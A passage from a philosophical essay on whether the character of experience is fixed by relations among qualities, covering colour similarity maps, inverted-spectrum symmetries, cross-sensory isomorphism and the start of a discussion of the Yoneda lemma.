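All these methods treat dissimilarity as distance. In mathematics, a distance must meet four conditions. Everything is at distance zero from itself, different things are more than zero apart, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and going from a to c directly is never longer than going by way of b. The last condition is called the *triangle inequality*.

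People's judgements don't always meet these conditions. According to *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis*, researchers have repeatedly found that judgements about colours, faces and objects are asymmetric, so that *a* can seem more similar to *b* than *b* does to *a*. An arrangement of points can't represent this asymmetry unless we add something to the arrangement. The experiment with 93 colours couldn't have revealed an asymmetry, because the researchers treated each pair of colours as unordered.

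The triangle inequality raises a different problem, because it is too easy to satisfy. Blumson's *Distance and Dissimilarity* (2018) explains how to satisfy it by setting each item's distance from itself to zero and rescaling all other dissimilarities to between 1 and 2 while keeping their order. Any two of these rescaled distances add up to at least 2, so the distance between two items never exceeds the sum of their distances from a third. This works for almost any consistent ranking of pairs from most to least similar, so the fact that a ranking fits *some* distance tells us very little about the ranking.

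For the comparison between dissimilarity and distance to mean more, it should make sense to say that one pair is twice as different as another. Blumson considers two conditions that together would make a ranking of pairs by dissimilarity enough to fix such proportions. The first is that whenever a and b are more different than c and d, something between a and b is exactly as different from a as c is from d. The second is that a finite number of small steps leads from anything to anything else.

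Blumson argues that things in general never meet both conditions. Actual things leave too many gaps, and although possible things fill them, some possible things are too far apart. For instance, adding one book at a time to an ordinary library never produces an infinite library.

Colours may be an exception. We seem to find intermediate shades wherever we look for them, and a finite series of barely noticeable changes connects any two colours. Blumson's argument is about dissimilarity in general, so it doesn't rule out this exception.

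Even so, ratings may not reveal the true proportions, because a rating scale has a ceiling. In the invented table, yellow and blue are each 5 from red and 7 from each other, and the map accounts for this by adding a second dimension. But suppose the colours really lie on a line, with blue at −5, red at 0, orange at 3 and yellow at 5. Blue is then 10 from yellow and 8 from orange, but someone using a scale that stops at 7 must rate both pairs 7. Five of the six ratings then match the table, and the sixth, for orange and yellow, is off by 1, so part of a map's shape can come from the scale.

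### Experience or judgement?

Ratings may also reflect people's concepts as well as their experience. Someone might rate two shades as similar partly because the word "blue" applies to both. Kawakita and colleagues accept that similarity judgements can include conceptual information, and they call a measured structure only an approximation of the structure of experience. Their participants saw each pair for only a quarter of a second, but could still use what they knew about colours when choosing a number.

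Bosten and Franklin raise a different worry, that similarity tasks can't isolate the processes specific to colour qualia. Models of basic colour signals in early vision already account well for the maps that researchers get from similarity ratings. The visual system also represents colour at many levels, from the cones in the eye to areas across the cortex, and a difference at any of these levels could change people's ratings.

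Researchers can't tell from a map alone which stage of processing gave it its shape. The map may still represent experience accurately, because if early signals shape what people experience, the two should have a similar structure.

### When does a structure belong to experience?

Even if the ratings are accurate and meet the conditions for distance, the map might be just a convenient summary of experiences, as a list of students by surname summarises a class. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* proposes a condition for distinguishing such a summary from a structure of experience itself.

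Kleiner and Ludwig think that researchers have mostly relied on a weaker standard, which requires that the items in the structure correspond to aspects of experience, such as colour qualities, and that the structure obey its own mathematical rules. This standard is too permissive, because if a set of distances meets it, so does the same set with every distance multiplied by any positive number.

Structures that contradict each other can also meet the standard. A *topology* on a set specifies which collections of its members count as "open", and so, roughly, which members are grouped together. We can give the set of colours a topology that separates every colour from the others, or one that only divides the colours into two groups, wherever we choose to draw the line. Both obey the rules for a topology, but they are incompatible. We can also construct them without knowing anything about what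 colours are like, which suggests that the standard has little to do with experience.

Kleiner and Ludwig keep both parts of the old standard and also require that, for each relation in the structure, some aspect of experience changes exactly when the relation is not preserved. The test uses *variations*, which are changes from one experience to another.

In Kleiner and Ludwig's example of three colour chips, suppose the left one looks less similar to the reference than the right one does. If we swap the colours of these two chips, both the order of similarity and the experienced comparison reverse. If we replace them with two new colours in the same order, the left one still looks less similar. The order and the experience change together, so the relation "less similar to the reference than" belongs to experience itself. Kleiner and Ludwig call this relation a strict partial order, which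 requires, among other things, that if a is less similar to the reference than b, and b less similar than c, then a is less similar than c. They regard it as an empirical question whether people's experiences always conform to this.

Exact distances don't seem to pass the test, since changing the numbers while keeping all the comparisons the same would correspond to nothing in experience. The distances on a colour map belong to experience only as far as the comparisons fix them. If Blumson's two conditions hold for colours, the comparisons may be enough, since the order of similarity then also determines the proportions between distances.

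But participants in the experiment with 93 colours never saw two pairs at once. The researchers worked out from separate ratings that the colours in one pair looked more different than those in another, so this comparison need not have been part of anyone's experience. Tasks that show three colours at a time are closer to the example of the chips.

### From matching structure to the same experience

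Kawakita and colleagues treat a successful alignment as a necessary condition for two people to have the same experiences, but not as sufficient evidence that they do. They also conjecture that if two structures don't match exactly, the two people must have different experiences. An earlier workshop paper by Kawakita et al. concluded that one typical person's red "is indeed" another's, "from a structural perspective". The 2025 article says instead that the two are "relationally equivalent", which is harder to misunderstand.

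They illustrate why a match isn't sufficient with large language models, whose colour similarities can also be aligned with those of people with typical vision. They don't infer from this that the models are conscious.

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects more generally to inferring from shared structure that people see the same colours. He argues that if one person sees red differently from another, that person may see every other colour differently too, while the structure of their experiences remains the same. Comparing similarities would not reveal this difference.

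One response is to compare more relations. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (2026) proposes that researchers should call two people's structures equivalent only if the whole of one aligns very well with the whole of the other. A set of 93 plain discs on a grey background covers only a small part of anyone's visual experience, and a mismatch in the rest could show that two people's experiences differ even if their structures for the discs match.

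Measuring more relations wouldn't settle Allen's objection, though, because he allows all the relations to be the same. A structuralist will answer that if every relation matched, nothing else could differ. A complete match would then be sufficient for sameness of experience, but this claim needs an argument that doesn't rely on the similarity ratings.

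## Inverted and symmetrical colour spaces

Allen's objection goes back to the seventeenth century, when John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow and would sort flowers the same way, so Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* credits him with the first explicit description of such a case, which philosophers now call the *inverted spectrum*. The name is a little misleading, because the light and the colours of objects stay the same. Lemons are still yellow, but one person's experience of them is like another person's experience of violets.

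According to PhilPapers' *The Inverted Spectrum*, the usual targets of inverted spectrum arguments are physicalism, the view that physical facts settle all the facts about the mind, and functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever has certain causes and effects. Most philosophers who use these arguments are not arguing against structuralism. Two people with inverted colour experiences are a problem for functionalism only if their experiences have the same causes and effects, as Ross describes them in *Spectrum Inversion*. For the case to be a problem for structuralism, every relation among one person's colours must also hold among the other's.

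This is possible if colour space has a symmetry, or *automorphism*, which is a one-to-one matching of the space with itself that preserves all its relations. Matching every colour with itself always qualifies, so the interesting symmetries are the *non-trivial* ones, which move at least one colour. The argument against structuralism then goes as follows:

1. Some quality space has a non-trivial symmetry, for example one that exchanges red and green.
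2. If so, there could be two people such that whenever one sees red, the other sees green in the same circumstances, and likewise for every other colour that the symmetry moves.
3. All the relations among these two people's experiences would be the same, but the experiences would differ in quality.
4. If structuralism is true, people whose experiences stand in all the same relations cannot differ in quality.
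5. Therefore structuralism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a structuralist has to reject one of them. Some deny that any quality space is symmetrical. Others accept the symmetry and deny that the two people's experiences differ.

### Counting the symmetries of colour

Suppose that twelve evenly spaced hues lie on a ring like the hours on a clock, with red at 12, yellow at 3, green at 6 and blue at 9. The dissimilarity of two hues is the number of hours between them, going the short way round. A symmetry can send red to any of the 12 places. The hue at 1 o'clock must stay next to red, so it then has 2 possible places. These two choices fix the places of all the other hues, because each must keep its distance from both. The ring therefore has 12 × 2 = 24 symmetries, of which 12 are rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and 12 are reflections. Turning the ring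 by six hours exchanges red with green and yellow with blue, which is the usual version of the inverted spectrum.

Kawakita and colleagues' program matched colours without using their names. A program that did this with two such rings would find 24 equally good matchings and have to pick one arbitrarily. On average, it would place one of the twelve hues correctly, which is no better than chance. Their program did far better than chance when it compared groups with typical colour vision, so the space they measured is clearly less symmetrical than the ring.

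Using more facts about the hues can reduce the number of symmetries. Red, yellow, green and blue are *unique hues*, meaning that each has a shade that does not look like a mixture of other hues. For example, one shade of green is neither bluish nor yellowish. Orange and purple are *binary hues*, because every orange looks both reddish and yellowish, and every purple both reddish and bluish. If a symmetry must also send unique hues to unique hues, only 8 of the 24 remain, since red can go to four places and yellow can then be on either side of it. This rules out turning the ring by one hour, which would send unique red to a slightly orange red.

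Chalmers's coordinates for colour have the same 8 symmetries if we hold brightness fixed. One of them exchanges the red–green coordinate with the yellow–blue one. Red, at (1, 0, 0.4), changes places with blue, at (0, 1, 0.4), and yellow changes places with green. Orange, halfway between red and yellow at (0.5, −0.5, 0.4), goes to a turquoise halfway between blue and green at (−0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Because the exchange preserves all the distances, the triple (1, 0, 1) is ambiguous between unique red and unique blue. Chalmers thinks the inverted spectrum is a problem for every structuralist account of experience. In a passage that *Inverting qualia with group theory* quotes, he suggests that exchanging these two axes may be the best way to imagine an inversion of human colour experience.

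Digital images offer another example, because they store each colour as amounts of red, green and blue. If only these three numbers and the distances between colours mattered, we could put the channels in any of six orders. Exchanging red and green turns orange, (1, 0.5, 0), into a yellowish green, (0.5, 1, 0), but leaves yellow, (1, 1, 0), and grey unchanged. Two people could therefore agree completely about yellow and grey and still be inverted for other colours. Real screens lack this symmetry, because pure green at full strength looks much brighter than pure blue.

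### How human colours break the symmetry

Human colour experience has similar irregularities. Yellow is most vivid when it is light, while blue is most vivid when it is much darker. If a woman's colours were rotated by half a turn but her vision were otherwise normal, the most vivid things she calls yellow would give her the dark experience that other people have of vivid blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she would judge the most vivid "blues" to be lighter than the most vivid "yellows", and other people would notice the reversal.

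She would also confuse some colours. People can distinguish more steps of hue between blue and red than between yellow and green, say 20 and 12. If she has only the 12 yellowish-green experiences for seeing the 20 bluish reds, some bluish reds that look different to everyone else must look the same to her.

Unequal steps also change the number of symmetries. In the Munsell system, which arranges colours in three dimensions by how they look, red, yellow, green, blue and purple are evenly spaced around the hue circle. A ring of five has 5 × 2 = 10 symmetries, but purple is the only binary hue of the five, so a symmetry that keeps the unique hues unique has to leave purple in place. Only two symmetries do this: the one that moves nothing, and the one that exchanges red with blue and yellow with green, which is Chalmers's exchange of axes. Differences in lightness also rule out this exchange,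 since the purest yellow is lighter than the purest green.

In 1999 the vision scientist Stephen Palmer looked for inversions that would avoid the problem with light yellows, and found three candidates. One reverses red and green, another reverses yellow and blue together with black and white, and the third reverses all of these. Reversing light and dark along with yellow and blue avoids the problem because it turns a vivid light yellow into a vivid dark blue, and blue is vivid when it is dark.

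There are also reasons to doubt these inversions. A reversal of red and green has to fit the many shades between blue and red into the smaller range between blue and green. Darkening yellow gives brown, which looks like a different colour, whereas darkening blue only gives dark blue. In *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument*, a reply to Palmer, MacLaury (1999) points out that the purest examples of red, green, yellow, blue, black and white all lie at different levels of lightness. An inverted person would therefore reveal the inversion when picking the best example of each colour from a chart.

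Palmer drew a general limit from such cases, which he called the *isomorphism constraint*. Behaviour can reveal the structure of someone's colour experience, but it cannot distinguish between experiences that have the same structure. This is a claim about evidence, so believers in intrinsic qualia can accept it as easily as structuralists can. How much it leaves unknown depends partly on the symmetries of colour space. If human colour space has none, and two people have the same set of colours, there is only one way to match their colours while preserving their structure. If they may have different sets, even an asymmetrical space could have the same structure as a set of completely unfamiliar qualities, perhaps those of another sense.

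Some of the proposed asymmetries involve more than colour. C. L. Hardin has argued that red is a warm colour and blue a cool one, and that people may not simply learn this from fire and ice. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), another reply to Palmer, argues more generally that the nature of colour experience depends on relations outside colour space as well as inside it. This gives structuralists more relations to work with, but they have to say what "warm" means. If red is warm because it resembles feelings of heat, its warmth is a relation, but if "warm" names something about how red feels in itself, its warmth is an intrinsic quality of the kind structuralists deny. Unwin, in *The Language of Colour*, argues that people don't understand these terms well, and that understanding red's warmth requires knowing the neurological basis for the association.

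Overall, the evidence makes an exact symmetry of human colour space unlikely. This is enough to answer the claim that ordinary people's colour experiences might be undetectably inverted, as Locke imagined, as long as the inversion only rearranges ordinary colours.

### Creatures with more symmetrical colours

Metaphysical structuralism is a theory of what phenomenal character is, so it must hold for every creature that could have experiences. One possible creature with a symmetrical colour space would therefore be a counterexample, even if human colour space is asymmetrical.

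Sydney Shoemaker's example is vision in black, white and grey. If we number the shades from 0 for black to 10 for white, mapping each shade g to 10 − g preserves the distance between any two shades. Shades 4 and 7, which are 3 apart, go to 6 and 3, also 3 apart. Critics reply that black and white are not interchangeable, because they relate differently to light and shadow. Dimming the lights makes a scene look darker, not whiter. But this reply again depends on relations outside the space of shades.

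Ned Block prefers to imagine creatures whose colours resemble ours but lack our irregularities. People readily give light red its own name, pink, but not light green. Block suggests that if human genes are responsible, there could be people who find it just as natural to name light green, and perhaps genetic engineers could produce them. Chalmers also appeals to aliens whose colour processing is more symmetrical than ours. Hardin doubts that such cases are as clearly possible as they seem.

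In *Color and the Inverted Spectrum*, Kalderon and Hilbert (2000) argue that any possible version of the inverted-spectrum argument must be unsound. They claim that "every possible quality space must be asymmetrical", which would rule out all creatures with symmetrical colour spaces. They explain what a colour experience is like by what it represents, and explain what it represents by its conceptual role. If this is right, symmetry is a problem because two qualities with exactly the same role would be one quality. But a defender of intrinsic qualia doesn't accept that roles determine qualities, so a structuralist who wants to use the asymmetry claim needs independent support for it.

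Suppose a creature has just two experiences, both uniform glows that are equally bright and equally useful to it. It can tell them apart, and exchanging them preserves every relation between them. A structuralist who insists on asymmetry must say either that this creature could not exist or that one glow has some relation the other lacks, but nothing in the description suggests either.

Left and right are a more familiar case of near symmetry. In Chalmers's model, places in the visual field are pairs (x, y), and reversing the sign of x preserves every distance between them. Facts about the lightness of yellow can't distinguish the original arrangement from the reversed one. Geoffrey Lee writes that an inversion of left and right in experience can be used to make most of the same points as the inverted spectrum. To move around successfully, the inverted person would also need the links between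 her intentions and her movements to be reversed, so that when she intends to reach towards what she experiences as the left, the correct hand moves. Lee finds it much harder to make sense of an undetected inversion of up and down.

Relying on asymmetry also has a strange consequence. Imagine a series of creatures whose colour spaces start out like ours and become slightly more symmetrical at each step, until the last creature's space has an exact symmetry. For every creature before the last, the relations between colours determine which colour is which, even if only through tiny differences in lightness or spacing. For the last creature they do not, although its experiences may be almost indistinguishable from those of its neighbour in the series. A structuralist can reply that triangles behave in the same way. We can identify a triangle's corners by its sides if the sides differ even slightly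 in length, but not if they are equal. This is a good reply if colours are like corners, but someone who thinks that each colour has its own feel will find it incredible that the feel should depend on such tiny differences.

### One case described twice

A structuralist can accept that a colour space could be symmetrical and still deny that inverting it produces a different situation. On this view, "Ann sees red where Ben sees green" and "Ann and Ben both see red" describe the same facts if all the relations are the same.

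The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s reached a similar conclusion because they thought a claim nobody could test had no meaning. Chalmers expects Carnap would have treated inversion this way. Structuralists don't need such a strict theory of meaning. They hold that relations are all there is to a quality, so two situations with the same relations have the same qualities, whether or not anyone can test this.

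Physics provides a model for the reply. Newton believed in an absolute space, so he had to accept that the whole universe could have been one metre further to the left. Leibniz thought that this would be the same universe, because nothing would have moved relative to anything else. The *hole argument* raises a similar question in general relativity. If we shift matter and gravity together across the points of a mathematical model of spacetime, we get a second model with all the same distances, and it is unclear whether the two models describe different worlds. Liu's *Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia* compares the question of which model is right with that of why red feels like red. The comparison is helpful, but people do not experience their absolute position, so we lose little by giving it up. Defenders of intrinsic qualia say that people do experience which colour they are seeing.

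The reply also has to deal with symmetry within one person's colour space. Suppose someone's colour space had an exact symmetry exchanging red and green. Red and green would then have the same relational description. If that description were all there is to a quality, they would be one quality, yet this person can see that they differ. The structuralist can answer that an equilateral triangle has three corners even though the distances between them don't single any of them out. Similarly, the relations can determine that there are two colours, and how different they are, without determining which is which. The structuralist therefore has to give up the claim that each quality has a unique relational place, at least in symmetrical spaces.

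Changes over time are harder to handle. Suppose that Ann and Ben both have this symmetrical colour vision, and that Ben wakes up to find that tomatoes look the way grass looked yesterday, and grass the way tomatoes did. He notices the change, and a structuralist can accept that it is real, because it consists in relations between today's experiences and yesterday's. Ann's colour experience has not changed. So it seems that tomatoes looked different to Ann and Ben on at least one of the two days, even though their experiences stood in matching relations.

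The structuralist has to answer that Ann's and Ben's colours were neither the same nor different on either day. Their colours would be like positions on two unmarked dials. Anyone watching one dial can see it turn, but no position on it counts as the same as a position on the other. This answer is consistent, but it means that two people with symmetrical colour spaces could never have the same colour experience or different ones. The problem is less serious for ordinary people if the irregularities of human colour leave only one way to match their colours.

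In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Inverted Spectrum*, Schoettle defends a view of this sort with a case of repeated switches. A person and their surroundings are physically identical every day, and every day the person exclaims that all the colours have switched again. Schoettle says that the same words express a different proposition each day. He takes this to support the view of Carnap and Hans Reichenbach that similarity and difference are fundamental when people represent coloured objects, and that there is no redness apart from the particular things we call red. His conclusion concerns beliefs about coloured objects, so it doesn't directly establish that colour experiences have only relational natures.

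### Unique hues and mixtures

The arguments so far depend on whether an inverted person is possible, and intuitions about that differ. Aldé (2025), in *Two geometric arguments against similarity structuralism*, thinks that earlier objections failed to convince many scholars because they relied on intuition. He argues instead that structuralism is incompatible with features of colour experience that scientists and philosophers widely accept. His target is the kind of structuralism that appeals only to similarity. He thinks it fails to account for structure, and finds this ironic because structure is what it ought to explain best. One of his arguments concerns the unique hues, and the other the rule by which pure colours combine into composite ones.

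Unique hues are a problem for a theory that uses only similarity. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, but its position between them doesn't explain this, because red lies between orange and purple in the same way and unique red doesn't look like a mixture of those two. On an evenly spaced ring, every hue has the same pattern of distances to the others, so the distances can't distinguish the four unique hues from the rest.

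Coordinates seem to do better than similarities, and Chalmers notes that they more easily capture the special status of the unique hues. Red is (1, 0) on the two hue axes, so it has no yellow or blue in it, while orange is (0.5, −0.5), a mixture of red and yellow. But this result depends on where we draw the axes. If we turn them by 45 degrees, so that one runs from turquoise to orange and the other from yellowish green to purple, orange becomes about (0.71, 0) and red about (0.71, 0.71). Red now appears to be a mixture of orange and purple. The distances between colours stay the same, so they don't determine which axes are correct.

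Structuralists could hope that the real colour space is irregular in a way that marks out the four unique hues. The usual arrangements of colour don't settle whether it is. The Natural Color System starts from the four unique hues and spaces the others by how much of each they seem to contain, while the Munsell circle has five evenly spaced hues, one of which is binary. The overview *Unique Hues* likewise treats the unique hues as one of several options for the basic dimensions.

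A structuralist might also question whether the difference between unique and binary hues is real. Arstila examined philosophers' reasons for believing in it and concluded that none is justified, although many people find the idea intuitively plausible. If Arstila is right, Aldé's starting point is weaker, but the difference may still exist. Aldé considers and rejects criticisms of these features of colour experience, and replies to possible objections to his two arguments.

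The rule about mixtures raises a separate problem. Of the 15 possible pairs of the six pure colours (red, green, yellow, blue, black and white), 13 can combine. There are yellowish greens and blackish blues, but no reddish greens or yellowish blues. Being at opposite ends of an axis isn't enough to explain why two colours cannot mix. A structuralist may say that a colour halfway between red and green contains neither because they are opposites, but black and white are opposites too, and the colour halfway between them is a grey that looks both blackish and whitish.

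The simplest response is to add "contains some of" to the relations that make up phenomenal character. Orange would then contain some red and some yellow, and unique red would contain no other hue. Aldé's target is a structuralism that uses only similarity relations, so this response may avoid his arguments, if containing some red is a relation and not a way of reintroducing redness as an intrinsic quality.

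The new relation would not be enough to prevent inversion. We can exchange red with green, yellow with blue, black with white, or the whole red–green pair with the yellow–blue pair, and every rule about which pure colours can mix will still hold. These four exchanges can be made in any combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 symmetries. Structuralists would still need facts such as the lightness of vivid yellow to distinguish red from blue.

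## Spaces of the same shape in different senses

An inverted spectrum only rearranges colours, but other senses have quality spaces too, and two of these spaces might have the same structure. Two structures are isomorphic if their elements can be matched one to one in a way that preserves every relation. Fink and colleagues point out that isomorphic structures are structurally indistinguishable. So if structuralism were true and some set of sounds were isomorphic to the colours, hearing one of those sounds should feel just like seeing red. This looks false, because seeing red seems nothing like hearing a note, whatever the resemblances among the notes.

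Unlike Locke's two men, someone who both sees and hears can compare the two experiences and notice a difference, so the structuralist can't dismiss this as one case described twice.

### Hues and notes

Notes an octave apart, such as one C and the next C up, have frequencies in the ratio 1:2 and sound so alike that musicians give them the same name. All the notes with the same name form a *pitch class*. Western music divides the octave into twelve equal steps, called semitones, so the pitch classes form a ring from C through C♯, D and so on to B and back to C.

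We can match the ring of twelve hues with this ring of twelve notes. If red goes with C and each step of hue with a semitone, yellow goes with D♯, green with F♯ and blue with A, and the distances between hues match the distances between notes. But the ring has 24 symmetries, so there are 24 equally good matchings, and red could go with any note. So the most a structuralist would have to accept is that the hues as a group feel like the notes as a group, not that any hue feels like a particular note.

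The match between hues and notes fails once we count more relations. On the ring, G is five steps from C and F♯ is six, yet C and G blend smoothly when played together, while C and F♯ sound harsh. Red's relation to green doesn't differ in any similar way from its relation to a slightly bluish green. Hues also mix in a way that notes do not. Red and yellow lights on the same spot give a single orange, but C and E played together remain two notes, and the D between them doesn't sound like a mixture of both.

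The rings also have different symmetries. If we raise every note of a tune by three semitones, the pairs that blended before still blend, and most listeners hear the same tune. But turning the ring of hues by three steps takes yellow, which is most vivid when it is light, to green, which is most vivid at a different lightness. Isomorphic structures must have the same symmetries, so these two can't be isomorphic. We also only hear a pitch class as a note at some height. Going up twelve semitones from C leads to a higher C, whereas going all the way around the ring of hues leads back to the same hue.

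### Brightness and loudness

Simpler spaces are easier to match. Brightness and loudness both run from faint to intense, so matching them only requires counting the steps, or just noticeable differences, on each scale. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, treats such counts as the only measure of similarity.

Suppose a creature notices a change in a light when it becomes 10 per cent stronger, and a change in a sound when it becomes 21 per cent stronger. If the strongest stimulus it can perceive is R times as strong as the weakest, and the noticeable change is a fixed proportion k, the number of steps is

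n = log R / log(1 + k)

If the creature perceives lights over a hundredfold range, n is about 48. If it perceives sounds over a ten-thousandfold range, n is again about 48, because 10,000 is 100² and 1.21 is 1.1². These numbers are invented, but they show how two scales can have the same structure despite different stimuli.

Only one matching of the two scales preserves the order from faint to intense, and it pairs the twentieth brightness with the twentieth loudness. If a quality is nothing but its place on its own scale, these two feel the same.

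A structuralist might object that "brighter than" and "louder than" are different relations. Lyre accepts that a structure needs specified relations, since a bare ordering could also stand for "older than". But it is hard to say how the two relations differ without mentioning brightness and loudness, which means using the qualities to explain the relations. If we describe both only as a number of noticeable steps, they are the same relation.

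For human beings, this match also fails when we add more relations. A colour's lightness affects how vivid it can be, and loudness has no obvious counterpart to this. People see black next to other colours, but they don't hear silence as one sound among others. Two lights on one spot produce a single brightness, but someone can hear a loud sound and a soft one from the same place. One relation does carry over, as Lyre notes, because very bright light and very loud sound can both hurt.

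### Is any real pair isomorphic?

The most cautious structuralist reply is that no two human senses have isomorphic spaces, which is probably true. The rings and scales matched only because we left out most of what people can compare. Rosenthal adds that hearing, smell and taste register location reasonably well but register little about size and shape, while touch registers far more about size and shape than about location.

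The reply protects structuralism about human experience, but metaphysical structuralism also has to hold for the creature with 48 steps of brightness and 48 of loudness. Let's call its experiences glows and hums, and suppose they vary in no other way. Rosenthal says a person's ability to discriminate stimuli varies over time. If the same is true of this creature, it might have 49 steps of loudness when rested and 48 when tired. Metaphysical structuralism would then imply that its hums come to feel like its glows when it gets tired, which would be very strange.

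### Relations across the senses

A structuralist can avoid this result by treating everything a subject can experience as one space. The creature can tell any glow from any hum, and this difference is a relation between them. Hendren and colleagues attribute a similar idea to the Qualia Structure paradigm, a research programme that characterises experiences by comparing them. On this approach, red feels as it does partly because it contrasts with other things in the same experience, such as the ticking of a clock.

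It is less clear how much structure there is between the senses. Rosenthal argues that there are no just noticeable differences between them, because no small physical change makes a light indistinguishable from a sound, and uses this to separate the senses without relying on how they feel. But if people can tell every light from every sound, discrimination shows only that sights and sounds belong to different groups. Exchanging all of the creature's glows with all of its hums would preserve every relation, so the structure determines that it has two kinds of experience but not which are glows and which are hums.

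To do more, relations across the senses would have to come in degrees, and experiments suggest that some do. According to *A Multimodal Symphony* (2025), people tend to match high-pitched sounds with sweet or sour tastes and low-pitched sounds with bitter ones. Follow-up experiments with real rather than imagined tastes confirmed this and linked salty tastes with medium-pitched sounds.

These matches may not reflect a likeness between the experiences themselves. *Music and art* (2025) discusses several explanations that the psychologist Charles Spence has examined, including shared vocabulary and shared emotion. People might match a high note with sugar only because they call both "sweet", in which case the match reflects how they use words. If they match the two because both are pleasant, the match does reflect experience, but the note and the sugar are alike only in the feeling they share.

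There is also evidence that the senses interfere with each other. For example, watching a speaker's lips can change which syllable a person hears. *Phenomenal Holism and Cognitive Phenomenology* treats such findings as evidence that the phenomenal characters of the different senses are not independent. These findings show that sight can affect what someone hears, but structuralists need the stronger claim that how a syllable sounds consists partly in its relations to sights.

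Mapping all these relations would be a large task. Adding 93 sounds to the experiment with 93 colours would raise the number of pairs from 4,371 to 17,391, including 8,649 that pair a colour with a sound. Mathematical models have made no more progress. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* models only a simplified visual field, and suggests that an experience involving several senses may be organised by timing or shared content instead of location.

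### A creature with only one sense

Suppose one creature experiences only the 48 glows and another experiences only the 48 hums. Each creature's whole space is then a single scale of 48 steps, so on the whole-space view, being one is exactly like being the other. The structuralist can't distinguish them by saying that one has eyes and the other has ears, because that is not a relation among qualities.

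Like Fink and colleagues' person with only one colour, the creatures could not know whether they were seeing or hearing. On the whole-space view, there is no such fact to know, because their experiences are neither visual nor auditory in character.

The creatures might still differ if a glow spreads over a field, with a left and a right side, and a hum does not. Hendren and colleagues treat the feeling of spatial extension as a quality in its own right, which needs explaining as much as the blueness of the sky does. On their theory, structure inside a single experience could distinguish the creatures even though each has only one sense. But we can change the example so that the hums also spread over a field, like the sounds in Chalmers's example. Hendren and colleagues would then have to appeal to an inner structure of the glow and the hum that introspection can't reveal, as they do for redness.

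### Losing a sense

The whole-space view also implies that someone who goes deaf should find that every colour and smell changes, because each quality depends on its relations to all the others. People born deaf would likewise see every colour differently from people who can hear. Fink and colleagues make a similar claim about colour blindness, but their holism applies only within a domain such as colour, so they are not committed to the claim about deafness.

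How much would change depends on which experiences count as possible for a person. If the space includes only experiences the person could have right now, a blocked nose would alter the look of the sky. If it includes whatever the brain could produce with working sense organs, a blocked nose would make no difference, but damage to brain areas needed for smell would change how the sky looks. Both results are hard to believe. The structuralist could say that people don't notice the change because their remembered colours change as well. This is consistent, but it means people can be wrong about whether the sky still looks the same to them, even though all their comparisons between colours are unchanged.

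A more moderate view is that relations within a sense determine which colour an experience is, while relations across the senses determine only that it is a colour. Losing smell would then not change a person's colour experiences, since they would still have sounds and touches to contrast them with. But a person who lost their other senses one by one would keep normal colour experiences until the last of those senses went, when all the colours would stop being visual in character at once.

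Rosenthal rejects holism even within one sense. He individuates a quality by its role in telling a stimulus apart from its barely distinguishable neighbours, so losing smell has no effect on red. He can also distinguish the twentieth glow from the twentieth hum, because one helps the creature discriminate lights and the other helps it discriminate sounds. But these are relations to physical stimuli, so his solution relies on more than relations among qualities.

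### Action, emotion and the body

Other structuralists could distinguish the senses by their links to the rest of a creature's life. People squint at a bright light and feel discomfort in their eyes, but they cover their ears at a loud noise and feel discomfort there. A forum post, *distinguishing sensory qualia using neural structure*, suggests that sight and smell feel different because of how the brain connects them to movement and to the other senses. It adds that when people imagine pure red, they usually imagine a patch with height and width, because of how visual neurons are arranged.

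Some of these links are felt, such as pain in the eyes or fear of a loud noise. They add qualities and relations to the space, which makes an accidental match between two human senses less likely. But a creature could have glows and hums that frightened it equally, hurt in the same place and made it run away equally fast. Felt links would not distinguish its glows from its hums.

Loorits (2019), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as a Structure in Our Brains*, argues that each quality is the structure of a vast network of unconscious associations in the brain. Red and middle C could then easily have different networks, even if they had matching places in their quality spaces. Loorits predicts that suitable brain stimulation would let people experience this structure directly, but the technology does not yet exist. His view is not structuralism in the sense of relations among qualities, since two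 people could make all the same comparisons and have different networks.

A sound's links to emotion and action can change, which raises a further doubt about whether they make up its felt quality. Suppose someone uses a cheerful ringtone for work calls and comes to dread it. Those links have changed, but it is natural to say that the same sound has become unpleasant. Someone who thinks the links make up the quality has to say that the sound itself now feels at least slightly different.

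### Could the two qualities be the same?

The boldest reply is that qualities with matching places are the same, and the intuition that they differ is mistaken. This can't be right for two qualities in one person. Rosenthal points out that someone can tell two stimuli apart only if they produce different qualities, and people easily tell a light from a sound. A bright light and a loud noise share at most their intensity.

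Shape is a better candidate, since a square coin seems to have the same shape whether someone sees it or feels it. But Rosenthal thinks that even for shape, each sense has its own qualities. He says people learn to coordinate these qualities very early in life, and then do it so smoothly that the qualities seem independent of any particular sense.

The reply is much more defensible for the creature with only glows and the creature with only hums, because neither can make the comparison. People who imagine these creatures probably think of a glow and a hum of their own. But a person who sees a glow in a silent room also feels their body and remembers sounds, and the creatures have no such experiences. Our conviction that the two must differ may come from these extra experiences.

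Defenders of intrinsic qualia will ask us to imagine the glow without the extra experiences. Structuralists deny that this is possible, because nothing would then make the experience a glow instead of a hum.

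## Formal arguments: the Yoneda lemma and Newman's theorem

Some researchers look to mathematics for a proof that relations are enough to characterise an experience. Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, hope that a theorem called the *Yoneda lemma* will eventually justify a relational definition of consciousness. An older theorem, which Max Newman used against Bertrand Russell, seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it implies that a purely structural description specifies hardly anything except how many things there are.

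### Knowing a thing by its relationships

The Yoneda lemma belongs to category theory, which studies things through the links between them. A *category* consists of objects and arrows. If one arrow goes from A to B and another from B to C, they must combine into an arrow from A to C, and when three arrows follow one another, it must not matter which two we combine first. Every object also needs an *identity* arrow to itself, which leaves any arrow we combine it with unchanged. Otherwise the objects and arrows can be anything. In one of Tsuchiya and Saigo's simple examples, the objects are experiences of a red sunset, a red crayon and red wine, and an arrow links any two whose colours are nearly indistinguishable.

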